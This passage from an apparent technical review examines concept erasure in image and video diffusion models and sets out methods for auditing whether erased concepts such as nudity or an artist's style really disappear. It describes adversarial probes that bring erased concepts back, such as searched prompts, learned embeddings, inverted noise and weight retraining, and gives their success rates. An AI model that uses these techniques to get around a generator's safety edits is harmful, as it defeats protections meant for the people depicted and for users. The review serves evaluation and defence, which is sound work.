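Suppose users type the artist's name half the time and the painting's title the other half, and the style appears with probability 0.001 for the name and 0.6 for the title. The energies are 6.9 and 0.5, and the formula combines them into 1.2. A plain average of the energies would be 3.7, which would greatly understate the leak through the title. In a test with four nudity prompts, the combined estimates ranked UCE, ESD and RECE in the same order as their leak rates.

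Mansi and colleagues take another approach to prompts that nobody has tried. They define a region of text embeddings around the concept's own, limited to directions related to the concept:

S_r = {x_c + Uα : ‖α‖ ≤ r}

where x_c is the concept's embedding, the columns of U are the directions, and r limits how far the embedding can move. Their method draws embeddings from this region, generates pictures and calculates an upper bound on the probability of the concept. The bound allows for both sampling error and mistakes by the detectors.

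On average, these bounds exceeded the recovery rates from prompt searches by 16.2 percent. Mansi and colleagues take this as a sign that searches miss substantial risks, but a cautious upper bound will normally be higher than an estimate even if the searches miss nothing. They also define the bound on an average over embeddings drawn from the region, so it could miss a small group of embeddings that nearly always produces the concept. The empty prompt may also lie outside the region.

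### What SCORE's guarantee covers

Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, offer what looks like a stronger result. Their eraser, SCORE, comes with a mathematical argument that the model's pictures become statistically independent of the erased concept. Let C be 1 if the prompt contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and let X be the picture. The goal is

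P(X | C = 1) = P(X | C = 0)

which is the same as making the mutual information I(C; X) zero. In other words, the picture should give no clue as to whether the prompt named the concept. During training, a second network, the discriminator, tries to guess C from the picture, and the image generator learns to make it guess wrong. Another term in the loss preserves the model's predictions for neutral prompts.

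A model's pictures can be independent of the prompt and still contain the concept. A model that painted every picture in Van Gogh's style, whatever the prompt, would meet this condition. In the three-prompt example, the prompts without the artist's name produce the style in 1.1 percent of pictures overall. If the edited model responds to the name with the same mixture of pictures, the mutual information is zero, but the painting's title still produces the style 60 percent of the time.

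Fu and colleagues argue that zero mutual information also protects against adversarial prompts. Their proof assumes that pictures from those prompts follow the same distributions as before, but an adversary chooses unusual prompts because their pictures differ from the average. The researchers acknowledge in their limitations section that new paraphrases or combined prompts may still bring out traces of the concept.

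There is also an error in the bound for imperfect erasure. Write e for the error rate of the best possible discriminator. The published bound is

I(C; X) ≤ log(1 / (1 − 2e))

The bound is infinite at e = 0.5, where the discriminator can only guess, and zero at e = 0, where it is always right. The accompanying text describes the opposite behaviour, with leakage vanishing as the discriminator approaches chance. The proof uses Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain C can be once the picture is known. This gives a lower bound on the mutual information, but the proof needs an upper bound.

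If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, a valid bound is

I(C; X) ≤ (1 − 2e) · log 2

The corrected bound falls to zero when the discriminator does no better than chance. At an error rate of 45 percent, it gives 0.07, while the published formula gives 2.3, which is more than the largest possible value of 0.69. However, the corrected bound holds only for the best possible discriminator. In practice, a developer has only a trained one, which may fail to tell the pictures apart because it is weak.

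SCORE may still work well as a training method. In Fu and colleagues' tests, a detector found the erased concept in 0.4 percent of pictures generated after erasure with SCORE, compared with 2.4 percent with MACE. Adversarial rephrasing succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against SCORE and 25.7 percent against MACE. These are empirical results, though, and the theory doesn't extend them to untested prompts.

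Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, also use mutual information, but they apply it to the pictures themselves. If giving the original model the concept's name changes its noise prediction for a picture, the picture probably contains something of the concept. They aim for a low score on every picture that the erased model generates, which is closer to limiting the concept's probability than SCORE's condition is.

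To preserve other abilities, Cheng and colleagues move the erased model towards the pictures that the original produces without a prompt, which can include the concept. In the three-prompt example, a model that matched this target exactly would still produce the style in about one picture in fifty.

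## Newer image models and video

Most of the experiments described so far, including Zhu's audit, used Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. Newer open generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3 and the 12-billion-parameter Flux, differ from it in how the text influences the image, what the network predicts and how the sampler runs. Each difference affects which routes to the erased concept stay open.

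### One attention layer for words and picture

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the text enters through separate cross-attention layers. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux are transformers that treat the prompt and the picture as one sequence of tokens, with each image token standing for a small patch of the latent. All the tokens attend to one another:

softmax([Q_text; Q_img] · [K_text; K_img]ᵀ / √d) · [V_text; V_img]

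The semicolons mean that the text rows are stacked above the image rows. The layer acts as cross-attention where image queries meet text keys. But the text tokens also attend to the image, so after the first layer their vectors depend on the image and the noise level. UCE's formula needs a fixed input for each word, which such a model has only in its first layer.

In Flux, a concept's name still has a traceable effect on the picture. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *EraseAnything++* that zeroing the attention to a concept's tokens removed the concept. A small misspelling brought it back, because the misspelled word has different tokens.

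Flux also encodes prompts with T5, a text encoder trained on text alone, instead of relying on CLIP's word vectors. This weakens Ring-A-Bell, which finds a concept's direction by comparing pairs of prompts. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the T5 words closest to the direction for nudity were unrelated ones such as "matter" and "according". On seven erased Flux models, Ring-A-Bell never raised the nudity rate by more than four percentage points.

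UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches against the erased model itself, still had success rates of 64 to 98 percent on the same models. The search took more than 20 minutes per prompt, partly because an input to the new T5 encoder contains about 18 times as many numbers as a CLIP input.

### Predicting a velocity

Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux use flow matching, which replaces the usual noising formula with a straight line from the clean latent to the noise:

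z_t = (1 − t) · z_0 + t · ε

Here t runs from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the velocity v = ε − z_0. The clean latent and the noise both follow from it:

ẑ_0 = z_t − t · v and ε̂ = z_t + (1 − t) · v

For the same noised latent, two noise predictions therefore differ by (1 − t) times the difference between the corresponding velocities, so ESD's target keeps the same form with v in place of ε.

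The new loss gives more weight to noisy latents. At t = 0.9, it weights the same error in the predicted noise 100 times as heavily as the old loss. But it still trains only the prompted branch, so the other routes can stay open for the same reasons as before.

Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) note in *GEM* that the usual samplers for Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 are deterministic. Inversion therefore suits these models, while a probe that adds noise between steps requires changing the sampler first. Such a change is possible, since EraseFlow, an eraser they analyse, uses random steps in training. Zhu's link between effort and probability also depends on random steps, so it doesn't yet cover deterministic flows.

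There is little evidence on inversion outside Stable Diffusion. Xiang and colleagues recovered erased parachutes from PixArt, which is a transformer. But PixArt predicts noise and has separate cross-attention layers, so their test provides little evidence about models that use flow matching or shared attention. They also report no untrained-network control for PixArt.

### Built-in guidance and fewer steps

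Ordinary guidance needs two predictions per step. In guidance distillation, developers train a student network to give the combined result in a single pass:

v_s(c) ≈ v(∅) + w[v(c) − v(∅)]

Flux.1 [dev], the version used in most erasure studies, and the video model HunyuanVideo both work this way. If c is the empty prompt, the formula reduces to v(∅), so a student that learned the formula perfectly would still give a usable empty-prompt prediction. That prediction may be unusable in practice, especially if the developers left empty prompts out of the distillation. EraseAnything and RevAm both use Flux's empty-prompt prediction successfully, which suggests it is at least roughly right.

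Distillation limits how far a user can turn up the guidance, because the distilled model learned only a certain range of strengths. It may also let developers train the empty-prompt prediction, as VisualErase does, with less collateral damage. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, an edit to that prediction can disturb every picture through the guidance formula. Ordinary sampling from a distilled model doesn't use the prediction, so the edit can't spread that way, although it could still affect other pictures through the shared weights. The losses in *EraseAnything++* don't train this prediction.

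Other models, such as Flux.1 [schnell], need only a few steps. Inverting one step of size Δ means solving

z_t = z_{t−Δ} + Δ · v(z_t, t)

Repeated substitution is guaranteed to converge if Δ · L is below 1, where Δ is the step size and L is the fastest rate at which the velocity can change with the latent. This means L must be below 28 with 28 equal steps, and below 4 with four. Larger steps make inversion harder, but with fewer steps it takes less compute to run a search backwards through the whole sampling process, as Zhu's does. Prompt searches also work on few-step models, including SD-Turbo, which Mansi and colleagues used for their results.

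### Erasers made for Flux

EraseAnything combines ESD's target with a penalty on the attention that the concept's tokens receive. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes the method as two nested problems, one that erases the concept and one that preserves the rest. The preserving part holds the velocities for other concepts steady and also compares attention patterns. It is meant to make the concept's pattern resemble those of unrelated words instead of a synonym's. (As printed, minimising the formula would do the reverse.)

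*EraseAnything++* limits how much each training step can harm the kept concepts. Suppose the gradient of the erasing loss is (1, 1) and the gradient of the keeping loss is (−1, 0), so a step along the first would make the keeping loss worse. With a tolerance of 0.2, the method adds 0.8 times the second gradient to the first and follows (0.2, 1) instead. In practice, it estimates this factor from recent changes in the keeping loss, so it doesn't need to compute a second gradient.

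The table compares erasure methods on Flux.1 [dev]. The second column shows how many body parts a detector flagged on the usual nudity benchmark. The last two columns give average CLIP scores for 100 artists whose styles the researchers erased and 100 whose styles they tried to keep.

| Method | Nudity detections | FID after nudity edit | Erased artists | Kept artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 605 | 21.3 | – | – |
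| ESD-x | 506 | 23.1 | 20.9 | 21.2 |
| ESD-u | 312 | 22.5 | 19.7 | 19.6 |
| UCE | 173 | 30.7 | 21.3 | 25.7 |
| MACE | 256 | 24.2 | 22.6 | 28.6 |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 21.8 | 20.7 | 26.9 |
| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 21.7 | 20.7 | 27.3 |

The two versions of ESD hardly distinguish the erased artists from the others. UCE gives the fewest nudity detections but has by far the worst FID. Fan and colleagues adapted these methods from another architecture, so better adaptations might improve the results. The gain from EraseAnything to EraseAnything++ is small.

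EraseFlow follows whole sampling runs. It starts with a run for a harmless anchor prompt, then trains the model to make the same run likely when the prompt names the concept. Grebe and colleagues show why this resembles older methods. If each step is Gaussian with variance σ², its negative log-probability is, apart from a constant,

(Δ² / 2σ²) · ‖v_θ(z_t, t, c) − v*(z_t, t, a)‖²

where a is the anchor. Making the run likely thus amounts, approximately, to matching the anchor's velocity, much as Kumari and colleagues matched its noise prediction, and again without training on noised pictures of the concept.

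*GEM* adds a push away from the concept. Compared with EraseFlow, it lowered the rate of unsafe pictures in the nudity case by 17 percentage points and raised the retention of other celebrities from 17 percent to as much as 75 percent. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes DVE, a training-free method that corrects the velocity only where it points towards the concept. Like Safe Latent Diffusion, DVE leaves the weights unchanged.

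### Recovering concepts from Flux

Jiang and colleagues' probe, ReFlux, keeps the prompt fixed and retrains a small part of the erased model. It increases attention to the concept's tokens and strengthens the prompt's effect on the velocity, with penalties to keep the rest of the picture stable. It changes the same text-related matrices that EraseAnything++ edits.

For ten objects and similar things, such as cars and soccer, ReFlux raised EraseAnything's rate from 25 to 95 percent. UnlearnDiffAtk reached 93 percent without changing any weights. ReFlux had a larger lead on relationships such as hugging, where it reached 69 percent and UnlearnDiffAtk reached 59.

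Van Gogh's style was harder to recover. It was among the classifier's top three choices for 22 percent of prompts with ESD, 28 percent with EraseAnything and 68 percent with Kumari and colleagues' method. RevAm's rates were similar, although it doesn't change the weights. UnlearnDiffAtk reached 24 percent against ESD on Flux, compared with 76 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.4. ESD may work better against this style on Flux, but Flux may also have been worse at imitating Van Gogh before erasure. The style results don't include a rate for the original model.

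In the nudity tests, ReFlux reached rates between 72 and 99 percent on the erased models but, like RevAm, it also raised the original model's rate to 100 percent.

Fan and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that EraseAnything++ had the lowest recovery rates under every probe. Ring-A-Bell succeeded against it 23 percent of the time, but only 11 percent of the time against one version of ESD. The improvement over EraseAnything under UnlearnDiffAtk is also uncertain. *EraseAnything++* gives recovery rates of 69 percent for the new method and 72 percent for the old one, but *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, which has several of the same authors, gives 83 percent for the old one.

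### Erasure across time

A video generator can leave a concept out of the first frames and bring it back later. Prompts also tend to be more detailed, because many video models use a language model to expand short requests. Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *T2VUnlearning* that an edit trained on the name of a dog breed failed when the prompt also described the dog's surroundings.

The method applies ESD's target to velocities but trains on detailed prompts. It adds one loss that limits the edit to the parts of the video that attend to the concept's name, and another that preserves a related concept. The researchers removed each component in turn when erasing nudity from HunyuanVideo.

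| Version | Frames with nudity | Score for drawing other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.1% | 88.6 |
| Full method | 12.7% | 87.0 |
| Without detailed prompts | 50.7% | 86.2 |
| Without limiting the edit's location | 0.5% | 81.8 |
| Without preserving a related concept | 8.4% | 68.4 |

Detailed prompts account for most of the erasure, while the other two parts weaken it somewhat but reduce the damage to other concepts. That damage was much worse when Ye and colleagues erased single objects from CogVideoX-2B, a smaller video model. A classifier recognised the erased object in 7.6 percent of frames, but recognition of the other nine objects fell from 78 to 54 percent.

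Fan and colleagues measure delayed returns by taking the videos that are free of the concept in the first tenth of their frames and counting how many show it later. Erased objects returned in 24 percent of these videos when the edit didn't extend through the layers linking frames, and in 7 percent with the full EraseAnything++ method.

Fan and colleagues' comparison with other erasure methods is less reliable. They list object-erasure results for Open-Sora, another video model, but their figures for the unedited model and three other methods match Ye and colleagues' figures for CogVideoX-2B to two decimal places.

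### What PROBE recovers

*PROBE* (Xie, Zhang and Liu, 2026) tests whether learned embeddings bring erased concepts back in video models. The method freezes the erased model and trains embeddings for a few made-up words on videos of the concept generated by the original model. It then compares the concept's detection rates before erasure, after erasure and after probing.

They tested T2VUnlearning, negative prompts and SAFREE, which removes the unwanted part of a prompt's embedding. The last two don't change the model's weights. Each cell below gives the rate after erasure, then the rate after probing.

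| Method | Ten objects, CogVideoX-2B | Nudity, CogVideoX-2B | Nudity, CogVideoX-5B | Nudity, Wan2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.2% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 67.3% |
| Negative prompt | 25.0% / 35.0% | 42.8% / 56.2% | 47.1% / 61.8% | 56.1% / 65.3% |
| SAFREE | 14.5% / 19.5% | 35.2% / 56.2% | 38.5% / 58.3% | 45.8% / 51.7% |
| T2VUnlearning | 7.4% / 10.3% | 19.6% / 28.9% | 11.1% / 12.4% | 18.6% / 31.3% |

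Xie and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress concepts in the output without removing them from the model. This is necessarily true of negative prompts and SAFREE, which leave the weights unchanged, so their results are more useful as a check on the probe. For objects, the probe recovered only about a third of what negative prompts had suppressed and an eighth of what SAFREE had suppressed, although all of it was still in the model. The probe can therefore miss a lot, and its low recovery rate with T2VUnlearning doesn't show that the objects were removed.

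The small rise for T2VUnlearning does not show that they remain either. The increase for objects is 2.9 percentage points. In a nudity test of T2VUnlearning, changing only the number of training videos varied the result by 5.4 points, from 23.5 to 28.9 percent. Xie and colleagues also used a single random seed.

Human raters saw less of the erased objects after probing, with the average score falling from 0.695 to 0.515 for T2VUnlearning and from 1.215 to 0.835 for negative prompts. With SAFREE, they saw more after probing. The nudity results on Wan2.2 are stronger evidence of recovery, since the detection rate for T2VUnlearning rose by almost 13 points.

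Xie and colleagues also describe erased concepts gradually returning during a video. Their curves for parachutes fluctuate with negative prompts and SAFREE but stay near zero with T2VUnlearning. For nudity, the average score with negative prompts on CogVideoX-2B is 0.26, with a standard deviation across frames of about 0.01, so there is little sign of a delayed return.

Training the probe also uses a second loss, which compares the predicted clean latent with the real one. This loss helped on the models in the table but made the probe less effective on HunyuanVideo. There, the probe raised nudity from 16.7 to 27.8 percent without the second loss, but only to 20.5 percent with it. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the model's built-in guidance, which they say makes the two losses conflict.

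The flow-matching formulas don't support that explanation. If the velocity is wrong by e, the predicted noise is wrong by (1 − t)e and the predicted clean latent by −te. Both squared errors shrink as e shrinks, so at any one noise level, reducing one loss also reduces the other. The second loss mainly gives more weight to noisier latents, which may suit some models better than others.

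## How to audit every route

Before testing an erased model, an auditor has to know who will use it and what they can change. A company that hosts a model usually lets users type prompts, and perhaps upload pictures, pick a seed or adjust the guidance. Anyone who downloads open weights can change all of these, as well as the weights themselves and the code that runs them.

### Who can reach what

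A user who can only choose a seed can't enter the starting noise that inversion finds, because a 32-bit seed selects one of about 4.3 billion random arrays. But an image-editing service may run the inversion itself, which opens the starting-noise route to people who never handle a latent. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out in *M-ErasureBench* that editing tools commonly turn a picture into starting noise before redrawing it.

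M-ErasureBench measures how much access to the erased model's weights matters. Weng and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, such as cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler, which adds small modules after the cross-attention layers. They ran each probe with the erased model's weights, or with only the public original as a stand-in. They used a detector to check 150 pictures of each kind for the object.

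| Route | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Prompt found by Ring-A-Bell | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| The same, from slightly altered pictures | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Noise found with the original model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
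| Noise found with the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Keeping the weights private makes learned embeddings much less effective, although altering the training pictures restores some of their effect. Private weights don't protect UCE against inverted noise. UCE edits only the key and value matrices, so with an empty prompt the edited model probably behaves almost exactly like the original, and noise found with either model works in the other.

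Weng and colleagues also propose IRECE, a defence that finds where the concept is forming during sampling and replaces that part of the latent with fresh noise. It cut the rates in the last row to 35, 54 and 42 percent. A hosted service could use it, but someone with the weights can skip it.

A developer also can't rely on keeping the erased concepts secret. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) showed that comparing the edited and original weights can reveal which concepts a developer erased, and how many. If the developer had erased the faces of people who asked for privacy, the edit could disclose their names.

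### The routes, one by one

The next table lists the main routes and a probe for each. Every row uses the original model as a control, so the table names only the additional controls.

| What varies | Access needed | Probe | Additional control | What it means if the concept doesn't appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with the concept's name | Any user | Ordinary sampling with fresh seeds | Unrelated prompts, to count false detections | The leak rate is below a stated bound for these prompts |
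| Synonyms, subtypes and indirect descriptions | Any user | Ordinary sampling from a list fixed in advance | Unrelated prompts | The same, for this list |
| Searched wording | Weights, a similar text encoder or many queries | UnlearnDiffAtk, Ring-A-Bell | Random text, with as many attempts | These searches failed within their budgets |
| Learned embeddings | Weights, or a service that accepts embeddings | Textual inversion | A model never trained on the concept | The search found no embedding from these pictures |
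| Empty prompt | Any user, if the service allows it | Ordinary sampling, many pictures | A model never trained on the concept | The unprompted rate is below a stated bound |
| Starting noise | Weights, or an editing service that inverts pictures | TINA+ | An untrained network and a never-trained model | This inversion method failed, though suitable noise almost certainly exists |
| Guidance and sampler | Any user who can change the settings | Ordinary sampling at several settings, combined guidance | As many attempts at the default settings | These settings don't bring the concept back |
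| Partial image | A service with image editing, or weights | Filling a hole, scored inside the hole | A never-trained model | The model doesn't supply the missing part |
| Activations | Weights | SAE-Audit | Random directions and another concept's direction | These directions, at these places, don't restore it |
| Weights | Weights and some computing power | Training on unrelated pictures, then on a few of the concept | A never-trained model with the same training | The edit survived this much training |

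Someone can use several of these routes at once, and some combinations work better than their parts do alone. In Lu and colleagues' tests, steering with an outside classifier recovered more concepts from UCE when they also added noise. Five guidance strengths, three samplers and 20 prompts already make 300 combinations. An auditor can't test every combination, but can draw some at random from a stated list and treat them as one more sampled route.

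A fixed list of prompts is easy to repeat and makes comparisons fair. But *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that it can overestimate robustness, since models often still generate the erased concept from indirect or combined descriptions. Zhu likewise advises reading the push estimate together with text searches.

### Controls

A recovery rate means little until the auditor has run the same probe on other models. Running it on the original model shows how well it works when the concept is certainly there. In Xiang and colleagues' nudity tests, learned embeddings succeeded in 46.5 percent of trials on an ESD model but only 3.5 percent on the original. VisualErase's score of zero under that probe is weak evidence of removal, because the probe also nearly always failed on a model with nothing erased. For Van Gogh's style, the same kind of probe succeeded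 in 60 percent of trials on the original, so a zero there is more informative.

The auditor also needs a network that lacks the concept, as a control. M-ErasureBench has no such control for inverted noise. Weng and colleagues inverted pictures from the original model, and the detector had found the object in 96.1 percent of them. A network that copied every picture perfectly would therefore score about 96 percent, close to the 93 to 95 percent in the table. The tests of TINA showed that an untrained network can do much of this copying. Weng and colleagues conclude that erasers disturb the link between text and image without fully removing concepts. That may be true, but their inversion results would look much the same if the erasers had fully removed the concepts.

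The untrained network takes little compute to run, but a model trained on other pictures is a much stronger control. When training one from scratch would take too much compute, the auditor can use an invented object, as described for the handover test. Probes that alter activations need the controls that Shi and colleagues used, which were random directions and directions for other concepts.

With both ends measured, an auditor can place the erased model between them:

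retained share = (e − f) / (o − f)

where e is the recovery rate for the erased model, o for the original and f for the model without the concept. TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style from the original model in 76 percent of cases, from ESD's model in 60 percent and from the untrained network in none, which gives a retained share of 79 percent. If a model trained on everything except Van Gogh had scored 50 percent, the share would be only 38 percent. The estimate would also be very rough. With 50 trials, the 95 percent interval around ESD's 60 percent runs from 45 to 74 percent, so the share could be anything from zero to about 90 percent, even if the two controls were exact.

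### Detectors that agree on the ranking but not on the pictures

Every count depends on the detector used. Zhu rescored the same 1,500 pictures per model with a second nudity classifier, which judges the whole image instead of looking for exposed body parts. The nudity rate fell from 88.2 to 44.3 percent for the original model and rose from 16.4 to 20.2 percent for UCE, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

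A third detector, based on CLIP, flagged 29 to 99 percent of pictures in sets where NudeNet flagged 0.8 to 18 percent, and it too kept the ranking. But the detectors' agreement on individual pictures was poor. Zhu measured it with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Zhu's values were at most 0.21. Suppose two detectors each flag 100 of 1,000 pictures, but have only 28 of them in common. They agree on 856 pictures in all, and chance alone would give 820, so κ is 0.036 / 0.18 = 0.20. Both detectors would report a leak rate of 10 percent, mostly from different pictures. (In Zhu's test, part of the disagreement arose because one detector flagged far more pictures than the other.)

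When rates are low, even the ranking of erasers can depend on the detector. On the indirect prompts, NudeNet flagged 1.4 percent of RECE's pictures and 1.9 percent of ESD's, while the whole-image classifier flagged 4.3 percent of RECE's and 3.9 percent of ESD's. These gaps are well within sampling error, so neither eraser clearly did better.

If an auditor knows how often the detector errs, a standard correction gives the true rate:

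true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Zhu corrected the measured leak rates for detector error, assuming a sensitivity (the share of real cases that the detector finds) of 90 to 98 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 to 5 percent. The correction changed UCE's rate modestly, from 16.4 percent to between 12.3 and 17.3 percent. It lowered RECE's rate from 1.4 percent to between 0 and 0.45 percent, so most of RECE's apparent leak could be detector error.

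Zhu argues that this correction can't change the ranking, which is right if the detector makes errors at the same rate on every model, but the rate may differ. VisualErase's nudity model sometimes produces blurred patches, which NudeNet tends to flag, so the detector would have a higher false-positive rate on that model than on one that draws ordinary clothes.

People therefore have to check some of the pictures. A detector with a 1 percent false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 15 of 1,500 clean pictures, few enough to inspect by hand, as Xiang and colleagues did with VisualErase's face detections. But checking only the flagged pictures can only lower the measured rate, because it removes false alarms without finding pictures the detector missed. The auditor should also give raters a random sample of unflagged pictures, without telling them which model made each one.

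Missed cases raise the upper bound on how often the erased concept still appears. If a detector finds only about 79 percent of real cases, as in Xiang and colleagues' nudity evaluation, and flags nothing in 1,500 pictures, the true rate could be as high as 0.31 percent, compared with 0.25 percent if the detector missed nothing.

Finally, the detector that scores a probe shouldn't also guide it, as happened in the RevAm style tests.

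### From counts to bounds

For N independent pictures with no hits, the exact 95 percent interval described earlier has the upper limit

p_U = 1 − 0.025^(1/N)

or roughly 3.7 / N. A test of 50 pictures can't rule out a rate of 7.1 percent.

With several routes, the auditor also has to allow for more chances to be wrong. Each upper limit has up to a 2.5 percent chance of being too low, so with ten routes the chance that at least one is too low could reach 25 percent. The simplest remedy is to divide the allowed error among the m routes:

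p_U = 1 − (0.025 / m)^(1/N)

| Pictures per route, no hits | One route tested | Each of ten routes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1% | 11.3% |
| 500 | 0.74% | 1.19% |
| 1,500 | 0.25% | 0.40% |
| 36,900 | 0.010% | 0.016% |

Adding routes takes little extra computing time. About 2,400 pictures per route would bring the bound for ten routes back to 0.25 percent. Zhu's 1,500 pictures took a few minutes on one graphics card, so even the last row is feasible with ordinary sampling.

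Pooling the pictures from all routes bounds only the average rate. Ten routes with 50 clean pictures each give 500 clean pictures and a bound of 0.74 percent on that average. The average would still be within the bound if nine routes had a rate of zero and one had a rate of 7 percent. Complete erasure, as defined earlier, requires a low probability on every route, and a user can choose the worst one.

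The interval also accounts only for variation in what the auditor sampled at random. Zhu's 1,500 pictures for explicit nudity prompts came from four prompts, repeated with different seeds, so they measure the leak rate precisely for those four but give little information about other prompts. An auditor who wants the leak rate for prompts in general has to sample the prompts too, and should treat each prompt as the independent unit if pictures from the same prompt tend to have the same result.

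An average over concepts can hide large differences between them. In M-ErasureBench, embeddings learned on Receler's models brought back the erased object in 56 percent of pictures on average, but the rate was 18 percent for birds and 92 percent for dogs.

### Why searches need their own figures

An auditor can't pool searches with ordinary samples, because each search trial includes many attempts, uses the failed ones to guide later ones, and stops when one succeeds.

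Suppose a model produces the concept once in 1,000 pictures, a leak rate of 0.1 percent. A crude search that makes up to 1,000 pictures per trial would then have a recovery rate of 63 percent. If the auditor pooled 30 successes from 50 such searches with 1,500 clean samples, the combined rate of 1.9 percent would not be the probability of any event.

An audit should therefore report the number of attempts with each recovery rate, and ideally a curve showing how the rate grows with more attempts. If 50 searches all fail, the upper limit is still 7.1 percent, but that limit applies only to the chance that this search, with this budget, succeeds on a similar prompt. A better search may succeed much more often on the same prompts.

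Once a search finds a prompt or embedding that brings back the erased concept, the auditor can measure the leak rate by generating pictures from that same input with fresh seeds and counting how many show the concept. Fresh seeds matter because the search may have picked an input that happened to work with the old ones. Zhu followed this rule when repairing models, using one set of seeds to find the leaks, another to tune the repair and a third for the final count.

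### Damage and neighbouring concepts

A model that draws nothing recognisable would pass every test so far, so an audit also needs to measure collateral damage on the same copy of the model. The usual unrelated prompts aren't enough for this. On eight such prompts, Zhu found an average CLIP score of 0.259 for ESD's models and 0.262 for the original, which looks like almost no harm.

An audit can also prompt for concepts similar to the erased one. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) collected more than 100 concepts, grouped by how they relate to the erasure target. They erased 15 artists' styles one at a time, each time prompting for artists with similar styles, such as Cézanne after erasing Van Gogh. They then used CLIP to classify whose style each image showed.

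| Model | Erased artist | Paraphrases of the erased concept | Similar artists, to be kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.3% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| ESD | 15.1% | 61.9% | 40.3% |
| UCE | 21.1% | 52.2% | 61.0% |
| MACE | 20.2% | 36.7% | 49.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 14.5% | 37.4% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.7% | 45.3% | 22.8% |

Receler removes the named artist most thoroughly but does the most harm to similar artists. UCE protects similar artists but still generates the erased artist's style for about half of the paraphrases. Amara and colleagues tried to ease this trade-off by adding similar concepts to the list of things to keep. This preserved those concepts better, but the more of them they added, the more the erased concept came back. The earlier two-number example of UCE shows the same trade-off, because protecting a related artist also preserved much of the style in the painting's title.

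They also found damage that a classifier doesn't detect, such as misplaced body parts and lost sharpness. Eleven participants compared 50 pairs of pictures of concepts that erasure should have left intact. The participants generally preferred the original model's pictures to UCE's for quality and lack of distortion.

*SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found much more damage to close neighbours of the erased concept than to random concepts. Mapping the erased concept to an unrelated one suppressed it strongly but caused the most harm, while mapping it to an overlapping one caused less harm but erased less.

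Someone also has to decide which neighbours belong to the concept. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 79 everyday objects in 11 broad categories. Each object has 64 prompts that combine sizes, colours and materials, for a total of 5,056. If a developer erases "car", the model should no longer generate a red car but should still generate a bus.

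Saha and colleagues tested six erasers and found that they removed their targets incompletely and also suppressed other objects. Erased objects and their variants still appeared in 23 to 34 percent of pictures, down from 93 percent. Objects outside the erased set appeared in 53 to 67 percent, down from 92 percent.

Erasing a whole category hardly worked. After "vehicle" was erased, prompts for particular vehicles still produced a vehicle in at least 91 percent of pictures. In seven of the 11 categories, that figure was above 80 percent for every eraser, according to the detailed results (the count is six in one place in the paper's text and eight in another). These edits mostly target the category's name, so this isn't surprising, but a developer who had tested only the word "vehicle" would have missed it. Erasing an object's 63 variants one after another worked better than erasing them all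 at once.

The same study found that an erased object's attributes can move to another object in the picture. When the prompt asked for a wooden bench and a bird, a model with benches erased drew a wooden bird. The share of pictures with this error rose from 35 percent to between 52 and 61 percent.

*EMMA* (2025) is broader, applying 13 metrics to five erasers across objects, celebrities, art styles, explicit content and copyrighted material. It reports the same two weaknesses: indirect prompts still produce the erased concept, and the model can no longer draw things that look similar to it. Some erasers also increased gender and ethnicity bias compared with the original model. An auditor who checks only whether a person appears in the picture would miss this bias.

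These results support Fuchi and Takagi's complaint that the common test with ten object classes is too simple. An auditor should write down in advance which variants count as the concept and which related concepts the model must still be able to generate. Otherwise, the same picture of a jeep could count as a leak in one audit and as successful preservation in another.

### What the finished audit can claim

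Suppose an auditor samples 1,500 pictures from each of ten routes and finds no Van Gogh. The developer can then say, with 95 percent confidence for all ten routes together, that none produces a detectable Van Gogh in more than 0.40 percent of pictures under the listed prompts and settings. For the searched routes, the developer can say only which methods failed and how long they ran.

An audit uses a finite list of probes, so it can't support claims about routes those probes don't test. For example, an audit of STEREO's celebrity erasure without TINA+ would have reported six recovery rates of zero and missed one of 94 percent. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026), which presents its own eraser, calls measuring absolute completeness "a fundamental challenge".
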